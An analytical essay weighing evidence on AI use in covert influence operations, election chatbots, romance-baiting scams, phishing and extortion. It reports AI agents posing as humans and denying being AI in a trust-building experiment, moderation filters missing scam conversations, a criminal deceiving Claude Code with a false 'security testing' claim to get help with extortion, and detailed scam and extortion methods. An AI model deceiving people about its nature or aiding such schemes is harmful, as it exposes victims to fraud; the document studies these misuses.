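OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The company rates them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material travels and what reactions it provokes, but not how many people it persuades. The scale runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform without spreading, to 6.

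| OpenAI report | Operation | Signs of an audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Russian campaign in Latin America | Press coverage, official denials, a response from a member of the European Parliament | 5 |
| October 2026 | Iranian articles under false names | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| October 2026 | Comments by the same Iranian operation | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
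| August 2026 | Russian promotion of a supposed research institute | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| June 2026 | Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs | Little sign of interest from real users | 2 and 1 |
| February 2026 | Russian campaign in Argentina | Some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| May 2024 | The first five operations that OpenAI reported | Little or none | 2 at most |

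The Russian campaign in the October report is the first that OpenAI has rated 5. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news story about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that during protests in Bolivia, the same group released a fake recording about an imminent state of emergency and a water shutdown in La Paz, which the government had to deny.

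AI probably contributed little to that reach. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and only a minority of their work with it involved fake material. They also ran a supposed research centre whose Latin American employees apparently did not know they worked for Russians. The operators took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warns against taking their claims of success at face value.

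The Iranian operation relied more on AI, using it to polish its long English articles and to write the emails offering them to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that such an operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. That figure doesn't measure how many people read the articles, which often drew few comments or reactions.

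The August operation used other people's work and reputations to make an institute look credible to visitors to its website. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked on the site came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author's name. The site also claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. However, the institute's social media posts attracted few people.

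Among the 30 operations, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Fluent AI writing can help an operator get material past an editor and in front of the outlet's readers. Producing thousands of comments is easier, but they may go unread.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 could use AI openly, and they spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

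Some campaigns also held text conversations with voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how a campaign gives a chatbot approved material and instructions. The chatbot can then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who wants to restrict new data centres and calls himself "personally pretty against AI", used such chatbots because he wanted voters to feel heard. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some firms in the business expect the method to transform campaigning, while others think political texts are an annoyance that AI will not improve.

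In one campaign, Tadepalli reports, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 100,000 people on the list, that means 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if everyone who replied moved by 12 points, as in the laboratory, the average across the list would be small:

12 × 0.017 ≈ 0.2 points

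That is probably optimistic, since some people must have replied only once, perhaps to ask the campaign to stop. But voters might have ignored a human volunteer's texts just as often, so a low reply rate is not necessarily a failure of AI. The conversations also took little labour, and the campaign could use what it learned from them to choose whom to approach next.

### Is attention the bottleneck?

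Tadepalli concludes that AI can win arguments but cannot make people listen, because voters and social media users are busier, more suspicious and surrounded by more competing messages than volunteers in experiments. He argues that if AI persuasion were as powerful in elections as in experiments, Republicans should have gained from a late swing that the polls partly missed. He also mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts posting against export controls on chips. He doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but he has no measurements of their effect.

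*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes the same argument and includes a cost estimate. Zhongren Chen's team calculated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI makes the conversation itself extremely cheap, so the total should have fallen much further if conversation had been the main expense. Most of the remaining cost presumably comes from getting people to listen.

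Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, judges AI to be more persuasive than an ordinary person but less persuasive than a typical professional persuader. Linch uses a broader definition of persuasion than the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters, one that includes capturing attention and building relationships, so the two findings can be consistent. AI may be better than professionals once a conversation has started but worse at persuasion as a whole. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, which is reasonable only if such effects would be visible.

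Election results are a poor way to look for small persuasive effects. A president's party often loses midterm seats, and the Republicans might have lost by more without their advertisements. Comparing the results with polls doesn't solve this, because polls would already reflect some of the persuasion. Anyone who changed their mind in September would have given a pollster the new answer in October. A four-point polling error could also easily hide a half-point effect. Most of the money went on advertisements, which cannot answer objections and rarely change votes in general elections, whoever makes them. The midterms are evidence against an enormous effect, but only weak evidence about a small one. A campaign could learn much more by texting a random half of its list and comparing the two halves.

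Successful covert campaigns are also hard to count. OpenAI can only expose operators who use its models, and its June report notes that China's strategy for such operations favours Chinese models run on local machines. The Russsome operators in the October report were caught partly because they used ChatGPT for their own paperwork, which a more careful group would have avoided. According to the Zurich team's draft, users of r/changemyview never suggested that the accounts might be AI. The known cases may therefore over-represent careless operators. But a hidden campaign that swayed millions of people would probably leave some trace in surveys, so undercounting is more likely to hide small effects than large ones.

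Small effects can still decide very close races. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply. In Hause Lin's experiment, about one American in 25 said a chat had won them over to the chatbot's candidate. If the same share of those who replied switched, the campaign would gain 17,000 × 0.04 = 680 votes. If all of them came from the opponent, the margin would shift by 1,360 votes, or 0.14 percentage points if everyone on the list voted. That would change the result in only a handful of races, and the shift would be smaller if the opponent used a chatbot too.

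Getting people's attention therefore seems to be the main limit for operators who approach strangers, though not the only one. In the eight-week experiment with a hidden political aim, users were already talking to the chatbot every week, and it still barely changed their views. Limited attention is also much less of an obstacle to a swindler than to a candidate. Winning over 680 people in a million rarely changes an election, but a swindler who took $2,000 from each of them would make $1.36 million.

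## Scams built on a false relationship or identity

A scammer who takes enough from each victim can profit even if almost no one else falls for the scam. In *romance-baiting*, a scammer befriends or courts a stranger through weeks of text messages and then steers them into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 61,559 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $7.2 billion. That is about $117,000 per complaint, more than 800 times what Patrice Runner's company took from its average victim. Some of these frauds, however, began with an advertisement or an investment club instead of a courtship.

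### From first message to disappearance

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how these scams work, based on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had escaped from traffickers. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

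In the first stage, workers contact large numbers of strangers by message, often pretending to have the wrong number, or through fake dating profiles. In the first few conversations they find out each person's age, job, family situation and investment experience, and their team decides whether to continue. They drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts, much as Cormac Herley's model of filtering predicts. They persuade the rest to move to an encrypted app, where the dating site can no longer see the conversation.

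The scammer then builds trust through weeks or months of daily messages. One trafficking survivor had to pose as a successful woman in her thirties. The persona worked in the beauty industry because most men would not ask many questions about it. The scammer gradually brings up investing. One victim refused for a long time and told the scammer that it sounded risky. The scammer praised the victim's caution, apologised for causing any discomfort and asked for help managing his own account instead. Later he talked about moving to the same city and building a life together.

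Once the victim trusts the scammer, the worker has to hand the conversation to a senior specialist. The specialist introduces the victim to a fake trading website (a copy costs a little over $200). The site shows invented profits, and the victim can often withdraw a small sum, which makes the site seem genuine. The specialist then presses for larger investments. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees through the site, then disappear after the last payment.

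Victims may lose more money to other scammers who offer to recover what they lost. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about such offers in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, though that figure may include money lost in the original scams. Help Net Security describes one group that posed as law firms and as the FBI's complaint centre. The group used ChatGPT to write legal-sounding letters and invent credentials, and charged fees in advance.

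Most of the labour goes into the first two stages. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made contact and built trust, while the other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology. The paper's headline claim that a language model could readily take over 87% of scam labour rests on this one division. Many of the workers are captives. Managers threaten them with violence if they miss their quotas and trap them in debt with inflated charges, which one worker said included a bill for "breathing seaside air". The researchers identified more than 500 suspected compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, where managers arrange protection from local authorities.

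### What the compounds use AI for

All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI, from late 2024 onward, said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to rewrite rough drafts in a particular tone, translate messages into languages they did not speak, and suggest replies based on the conversation so far. They also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls. The 34 were not a random sample, but their accounts agree closely.

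Further automation was still at the trial stage. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described experiments such as having one worker use AI to reply to several victims at once. None reported an AI system that built trust without human help, and insiders consistently said the final stage was too important to automate.

OpenAI found a similar division of labour in a scam against men in Indonesia. According to Help Net Security, the scammers advertised a fake dating service and then led men through a series of "missions", each costing more than the last. They used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers, and to write reports that estimated how much each target would pay. Internal messages suggested that the group was dealing with hundreds of men at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, although the investigators could not verify the income.

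In these cases AI mainly makes existing workers more productive. Translation lets a scam compound approach people in many more countries, and drafted replies let each worker keep up more conversations.

### A week with a human and a machine

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could build trust on its own. They had 22 volunteers message two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, texted like a person and denied being a machine. Both followed a week-long plan modelled on real scams, but kept the conversation platonic.

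On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the humans with 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human partners, and a stronger connection with it. If there were no real difference in overall trust, chance would produce a lead as large as the AI's less than 1% of the time. The volunteers sent the AI 70 to 80% of all their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

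The result for the apps is less certain than the one for trust. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, it would do so about 18% of the time. The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it had earlier talked about helping a friend improve. Installing the AI's app may therefore have felt like a favour.

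The human partners were beginners who chatted as part of their job. Real scammers have months of practice and may face a beating if they fail, so they might do better. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, so the experiment did not measure how many strangers would have answered the AI's first message. Someone who installs a free app for a friend might still refuse to send that friend their savings. The experiment does show that an AI system from early 2025 could keep up a false friendship for a week, which is the work most of the compounds' staff do.

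When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, since a few volunteers had become suspicious during the week but nearly all of them had dismissed the suspicion. Another possibility is that the signs were fairly clear and the volunteers had no reason to look for them. If so, people who know that an online admirer might be an AI would be harder to fool.

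### Why filters missed the conversations

Asking the partner whether it was an AI would not have helped. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you an AI?", 20 times each. None of the models identified itself as an AI in any of the 300 answers. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

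The researchers also tested three tools that developers use to screen conversations: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations that covered contact and trust-building, and experts in these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations. Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% of the conversations, OpenAI's service flagged 18.8% and Perspective flagged 1.6%, and every flag was a mistake. For example, one tool classed an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

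Llama Guard did much better on other frauds, flagging 97.6% of conversations about fake tax demands and 75.6% of those in which a scammer pretended to have overpaid for something. These scams contain threats or demands for money, whereas a romance-baiting conversation may contain only friendly messages until the specialist takes over. The other two tools flagged none of these frauds either, because they are designed to find abusive language.

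A filter that checks one message at a time will therefore find almost nothing in the trust stage. AI companies can also see how an account behaves, so the test does not show that they would miss as much. An account that keeps up dozens of courtships and translates a supervisor's instructions looks suspicious even if every message is kind.

### Messages from a false sender

A scammer can also exploit a relationship that already exists. In *phishing*, the scammer poses as a bank, an employer or another trusted sender to get the recipient to click on a link or reveal a password. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to its recipient. Tailoring makes a larger difference when the aim is to make a false sender believable than it did in the experiments on political messages, where it added a few points at best.

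*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on about 7,700 staff at a university as part of its security training. For some staff, an automated system searched the web for their email address, summarised what it found and wrote an email tailored to them. About 10% of this group clicked on the link, compared with about 4% of those who received a generic email. Click rates were similar for generic emails written by a person and by an AI.

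People were still better at writing personalised emails. Of the 99 staff who received one written by hand, 24 clicked. But 100 such emails took nearly 12 hours to write, while the AI emails cost about 3 cents each. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, each click cost about $10 with a human writer and 30 cents with AI. A criminal willing to accept any victim would therefore choose AI, though one trying to deceive a particular finance director would probably still use a human writer.

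More information about a person did not make the AI emails more effective, and the staff with the most public information clicked less often than the others. The researchers found that the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the concrete details that made an email convincing, though people with a public profile may also be warier. The researchers used fairly small models that ran on their own hardware, so more capable models might do better. The university had set its spam filter to let the emails through, but this probably mattered little, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

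A smaller experiment found no gap between AI and human writers. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. But with about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a 20-percentage-point difference between the AI and the experts.

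AI emails can also look more convincing than those criminals send. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated the realism of AI emails at 4.17 on average, against 3.77 for existing phishing samples. The more personal an AI email seemed, the less suspicious participants found it. These are ratings from a study, though, and people may react differently to a message in a crowded inbox.

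Older people are frequent targets of fraud, but researchers have rarely tested AI phishing on them. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. One was an 85-year-old retired doctor whose bank had recently saved him from losing money in a real scam by declining the payment.

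The study included no human-written emails and no younger participants, so it cannot show that AI made the emails more dangerous or that older people are easier to deceive. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. All of these experiments ended when someone clicked, whereas a real victim usually has to enter a password or send money before losing anything.

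### How much help a would-be fraudster gets

A model could also teach a beginner how to commit fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests this for romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. The researchers divided each crime into six stages: planning, researching targets, creating a false identity, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection and expanding the operation. They asked 14 models for help with each stage, sometimes openly and sometimes under a harmless pretext.

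Another model graded the answers on a six-point scale, on which a refusal scored 1, general information scored 2, and ready-to-use material scored 4. Of the 20,088 answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 and 5.6% scored 4 or more. Among answers from models whose safety training had been deliberately undone, 22.5% scored 4 or more. Some effects of the safety training remained even in these models. One supplied backstories for fake dating profiles but added a reminder to be honest and not invent a persona.

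The models gave more help when requests came with a harmless pretext, but larger and newer models were not consistently more useful to criminals than older ones. The AI Security Institute concludes in its summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, that safety training matters more than capability.

This seems hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which every insider used ChatGPT at work. But a compound already has plans, websites and training courses. It needs translation and warm replies, which models readily provide because the requests look innocent. The institute's test measured whether models give criminals knowledge beyond what a web search would find, not how many hours of work they save. It also excluded cloned voices and fake video, included no model newer than 2025, and relied on experts to judge what a search would find instead of running one.

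### What the FBI counted

The FBI recorded about 1 million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with total losses of $20.9 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million of the losses. Interviews and experiments do not show how much money victims lose to scams that involve AI.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
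|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonation of officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

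Romance-baiting probably falls mostly under investment fraud, since that is where the victims' money goes. Scams in which a caller pretends to be a relative in distress, sometimes with a cloned voice, account for only a little over $5 million of losses in complaints that mention AI, although they get a lot of attention. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that the FBI had not previously counted complaints about AI separately, so the figures cannot show whether the problem is growing.

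The FBI points out that total investment losses are far larger than those in complaints that mention AI, and concludes that many victims do not realise AI played a part. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because it would look the same if most scammers did not use AI. The interviews are better evidence, because if ChatGPT is as common in the compounds as the 34 insiders suggest, AI must have been involved in far more than 7% of investment losses. Victims who may notice a flaw in a fake video still have no way of knowing that a scammer used AI to translate a love letter.

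The $893 million could also be too high as a measure of the harm AI caused. A complaint counts if it mentions AI, whether or not AI affected the outcome. Someone who invested in a fake AI trading program might mention AI even if the scammer never used it, and many victims of AI-assisted scams would have paid without AI.

Many people also never report a fraud. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America that true losses in 2025 were about seven times those reported to the FBI. The federation puts losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, also about seven times the FBI's figure, so it seems to have applied the same multiplier to both. That would account for victims who told nobody, but not for those who reported a scam without knowing that it involved AI.

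People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of those that mentioned AI. They may encounter AI scams less often or be less likely to recognise them. When they mentioned AI, their losses averaged about $112,000, compared with about $40,000 across all complaints that mentioned AI.

### Do AI tools make scams more profitable?

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that scammers received at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. It expects the total to reach $17 billion as it identifies more of their accounts. Scam operations with a visible link to a seller of AI tools took $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for the others.

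Chainalysis found that scams known to have bought AI tools were 4.5 times more profitable than others, but the size of the operations may explain some of the difference. According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis made the comparison by looking for known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency. Large operations have more money to spend on such tools. They also make more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to spot one that went to an AI seller.

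An invented example shows that size alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose that large operations take $4 million each and small ones take $500,000, and that AI tools have no effect on either. If 77% of the operations that buy AI tools are large, but only 6% of the others are, the averages are:

with AI tools: 0.77 × $4 million + 0.23 × $0.5 million ≈ $3.2 million

without AI tools: 0.06 × $4 million + 0.94 × $0.5 million ≈ $0.7 million

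The group counted as having no AI tools probably includes many operations that use AI. If a compound's workers use ordinary ChatGPT accounts, that use may leave no trace in cryptocurrency records. The comparison is therefore between scammers whose purchases of specialised tools can be traced and everyone else.

Chainalysis suggests that AI helps scammers both reach more victims and persuade them. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports Chainalysis's finding that AI-linked operations received 35.1 payments a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. The AI-linked operations received nine times as many payments a day but 4.5 times as much money, so if both kinds lasted equally long, the AI-linked ones took about half as much per payment. This fits a larger number of victims better than larger sums from each, although it could also mean that each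 victim paid more often.

Chainalysis sells tracing services to companies and governments, so it benefits when fraud looks large and technically advanced. This does not mean its figures are false, but outsiders cannot easily check how it decided which accounts belong to the same operation. It could provide much better evidence by comparing how each operation's income changed after it first bought AI tools with how income changed over the same period at similar operations that had not yet bought any.

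### The case for cheap and reliable methods

Insiders at scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to further automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying to use a model. This gives some support to sceptics who argue that organised criminals run businesses and will prefer whatever is cheap and dependable. Many forecasts instead assume that criminals will adopt autonomous AI agents as soon as these can run a whole scam.

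Long conversations are expensive to run on a model because it has to process the earlier messages again for every reply. Suppose a captive worker costs $20 a day and handles 20 victims, or $1 per victim. If an AI system sends each victim 100 replies a day and processes 5,000 words for each reply, it processes 500,000 words per victim. At $4 per million words, that costs $2 a day, twice as much as the worker. These numbers are invented, but they show how easily forced labour could lose its cost advantage. If the price of using a model fell by nine-tenths, the AI would cost 20 cents per victim. Prices have fallen since the interviews ended in 2025, so the comparison may already have changed.

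Reliability is a stronger reason for scammers to keep people in the final stage. An AI that usually performs very well but occasionally says something absurd is a poor choice for that job, however cheap it is. If a human specialist costs $1,000 per victim and a victim pays $117,000, replacing the specialist saves less than 1% of the takings, so the change would lose money if the AI failed with even one in a hundred of the victims the specialist would have persuaded.

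Criminals can also buy proven tools instead of developing new ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine, specialists sell phishing templates, lists of likely victims and services for sending fraudulent texts in bulk. Socure, which sells protection against fake identities, estimates that defeating an online identity check costs about $20 and takes half an hour, The Next Web reports. For criminals to adopt it, an autonomous agent has to be better than these cheap services that already work.

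Gressel and colleagues still consider full automation of the first two stages inevitable. They argue that models are getting cheaper, that police raids make large compounds riskier, and that syndicates will copy any rival that increases its profits. "Inevitable" is too strong for a prediction based on a few trials. But the sceptical argument is much weaker for these stages than for the last one, because an early mistake loses the scammers only one of many prospects.

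If AI took over the first two stages, the division in Myanmar could in principle shrink from about 300 people to about 40. It would then need fewer captives, so fewer people could escape and testify. But it might not be able to take money from many more victims, because the same few specialists would still have to handle each one in the final stage. The division would have to choose victims more selectively, recruit more specialists or let AI handle the final stage too. If the sceptics are right, compounds will keep recruiting people to write messages even as models get cheaper. They are wrong about most of the work if syndicates start to earn as much with far smaller workforces.

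## Extortion with stolen or fabricated material

A scam usually ends when the victim stops believing the story, but extortion can work even when the victim knows what is happening, because they pay out of fear of what will happen if they refuse. The extortionist often threatens to publish something, such as a company's customer records or an intimate photograph.

### What a payment buys

Suppose publication would cost a victim $10,000, counting shame as well as money. The victim thinks the chance of publication is 0.5 after a refusal and 0.3 after a payment. Refusing then carries an expected loss of $5,000. Paying carries an expected loss of $3,000, plus the payment itself. The most that paying can be worth is the difference between the two losses:

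(chance of release if refused − chance of release if paid) × loss from release

(0.5 − 0.3) × $10,000 = $2,000

The chance of release stays above zero after a payment because an extortionist cannot credibly promise to delete a file. The extortionist can easily keep copies, and the victim cannot check. A week after paying $2,000, the victim may get the same demand. If nothing else has changed, a second payment is also worth up to $2,000 by the same calculation. Five such payments would equal the victim's loss from publication, and the extortionist would still have the file. A victim who expects further demands should therefore value the first payment less. If the chance of release after paying is 0.45 instead of 0.3, paying is worth only $500.

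Some extortionists have a reason to keep their word. A group that extorts companies under a known name wants future victims to hear that it leaves payers alone. That may stop it from publishing a payer's data, but probably not from quietly selling a copy, which the victim would struggle to trace. Someone who threatens teenagers from a throwaway account has no reputation to protect. Still, publishing after a refusal often earns the extortionist nothing and uses up the threat, so the victim may overestimate the danger of refusing.

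### Searching stolen files and setting the price

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal told the agent that this was authorised security testing, the same lie that the man behind the "American Patriot" channel told Gemini.

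After helping with the break-ins, Claude Code sorted the stolen records, used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes. The notes included exact financial figures, staff numbers, and threats of trouble under the regulations of each victim's industry. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

An extortionist who searches the stolen files can threaten to publish the most damaging items instead of an unread archive, which raises the victim's loss if the material is released. This search was slow before AI, since a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 670 hours to read an archive of 10 million words. A model could read it for $40 at the invented price of $4 per million words used earlier for scam conversations.

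Knowing the victim's finances also helps the extortionist decide how much to demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten small organisations would each pay up to $20,000 and one large organisation would pay up to $200,000. Demanding $20,000 from everyone brings in $220,000, while demanding $200,000 brings in only $200,000, because the small organisations don't pay. An extortionist who can tell them apart can demand the most each would pay and collect $400,000.

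Anthropic also published simulated versions of the criminal's documents. The ransom note includes a promise to destroy the data after payment. A "profit plan" for a different victim, an organisation with donors, lists ways to make money from the stolen files besides extorting the organisation, including selling them and blackmailing major donors one by one. One option is to extort the organisation and its donors at the same time, in which case a payment by the organisation would not protect the donors. Anthropic does not say whether any victim paid, so the case is evidence that AI can prepare many tailored demands quickly, but not that such demands succeed.

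A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported more data extortion by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group with a history of large data thefts. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. They also breached a company that supplied software to businesses and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A customer in that position may be threatened over data it never held, and it has no control over whether the supplier pays.

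The affiliates also stored stolen databases for reuse and sale. In a separate case, a Russian-speaking criminal took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. An extortionist can still sell valuable data after the victim has paid, which makes the promise to delete it even less believable.

Anthropic describes these cases as the most notable and novel it found, rather than typical misuse. Like OpenAI, it sees only its own users, so its reports don't show what share of data extortion involves AI.

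### Intimate images made from ordinary photographs

*Sextortion* is a threat to publish intimate images of someone unless they send money or more images. Extortionists used to need a real image, usually one the victim had sent after being drawn into a fake romance. Image generators can now make a fake one from an ordinary photograph, so people who have never sent anyone an intimate picture can receive the same threat.

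An extortionist's promise to delete fabricated material is almost worthless, because even after deleting every copy, they can make a new fake from the same ordinary photograph in moments. The most a victim can get by paying is for the extortionist to lose interest.

The most recent figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. IWF and the charity Childline run Report Remove, which lets under-18s in the UK report sexual images of themselves. *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026) gives 394 sextortion reports for 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Boys aged 14 to 17 made 98% of them. Reports in 2026 have already passed the total for 2025, according to *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

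None of these figures shows how often the extortionist used AI. The IWF publishes two other counts that do concern fabricated images, but neither is a count of extortion:

| What the IWF counted | 2025 | 2026 | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sextortion reports from under-18s | 394 | Already above 394 | Whether any image was fake |
| Reports with at least one image that the child believed was fake | 397 | 420 by the end of June | Whether AI made it, and whether anyone made a threat |
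| AI-generated abuse images that analysts confirmed | About 4,500 | 6,310 by the end of June | How many children they affected, and whether anyone made a threat |

The second row comes from IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery* (2026). It includes images edited without AI, and it depends on whether the child believed the image was fake. Children have only been able to mark an image as fake since 2025, so part of the increase could come from more of them using the option.

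The third row, from the bdnews24 article *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), seems to measure a largely different problem. Those images depicted children aged 7 to 13, most of them girls, whereas nearly all the sextortion reports came from teenage boys. Image counts can also grow very fast from a low base. *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material*, from YJLC, a British legal centre for young people, reports that the IWF assessed 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385%, which implies it found only about 13 the year before.

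The British figures give a rough upper limit on the share of sextortion cases that involve fakes. IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'* (2026) says that analysts confirmed abuse imagery in 1,175 of the 1,894 reports the service received in 2025, and that more than a third of the confirmed reports involved sextortion, which is consistent with the figure of 394. In 221 of the confirmed reports, the child believed that at least one image was fake. Even if all 221 were sextortion cases, fakes would account for only 56% of the 394. The true share could be far lower, since the IWF describes the 394 as blackmail attempts after children had sent sexual images.

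That limit applies only to children who contacted one service in one country. Many victims tell no one, and those threatened with fakes may be more or less likely to ask for help than those who sent a real picture.

### A relative's voice

An extortionist can also use AI to fake an emergency. A caller plays a clone of a daughter's voice and tells her parent that he will hurt her unless the parent pays. He does not have the daughter, so paying cannot make her safer, but the parent has to decide without knowing that. Almost any payment looks worthwhile to a parent who believes there is even a small chance of losing a child.

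This threat is much less durable than one based on a file, because it fails as soon as the parent reaches the daughter by phone. The caller therefore has to get the money within minutes and can rarely come back for more. The FBI also recorded small losses from AI-related calls of this kind in 2025, even counting calls from people who merely begged for help.

Criminals may be able to buy a system that makes such calls in bulk. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, describes an advertisement on a hacking forum for one that supposedly phones people, talks to them and ranks them by how likely they are to fall for a scam. The seller's description is the only evidence that it works.

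### Groups that want obedience

Some extortionists want intimate material or obedience more than money. The best-known groups belong to the Com, a loose online network that includes ordinary cybercriminals and people who coerce children. One group, 764, engages in sextortion. Neves lists child sexual exploitation, coerced suicide, animal torture and incitement to arson and murder among the documented harms of the wider network.

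Extortion is harsher when the victim must send images instead of money. Paying $2,000 doesn't add to the threat, but sending another photograph gives the extortionist something else to publish. The victim then has more to lose if the images are released, so the next demand is harder to refuse. Lawrence Ray, who moved into his daughter's college dormitory, controlled one of his victims in much the same way. He had to be there in person, but a group that works online can do this to children it has never met.

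Neves reports at least 5,040 victims, including people and organisations, in cases related to the Com over five years, and considers this a significant underestimate. The figure combines very different victims, such as abused children and hacked companies. It also covers everything these groups did, whether or not they used AI.

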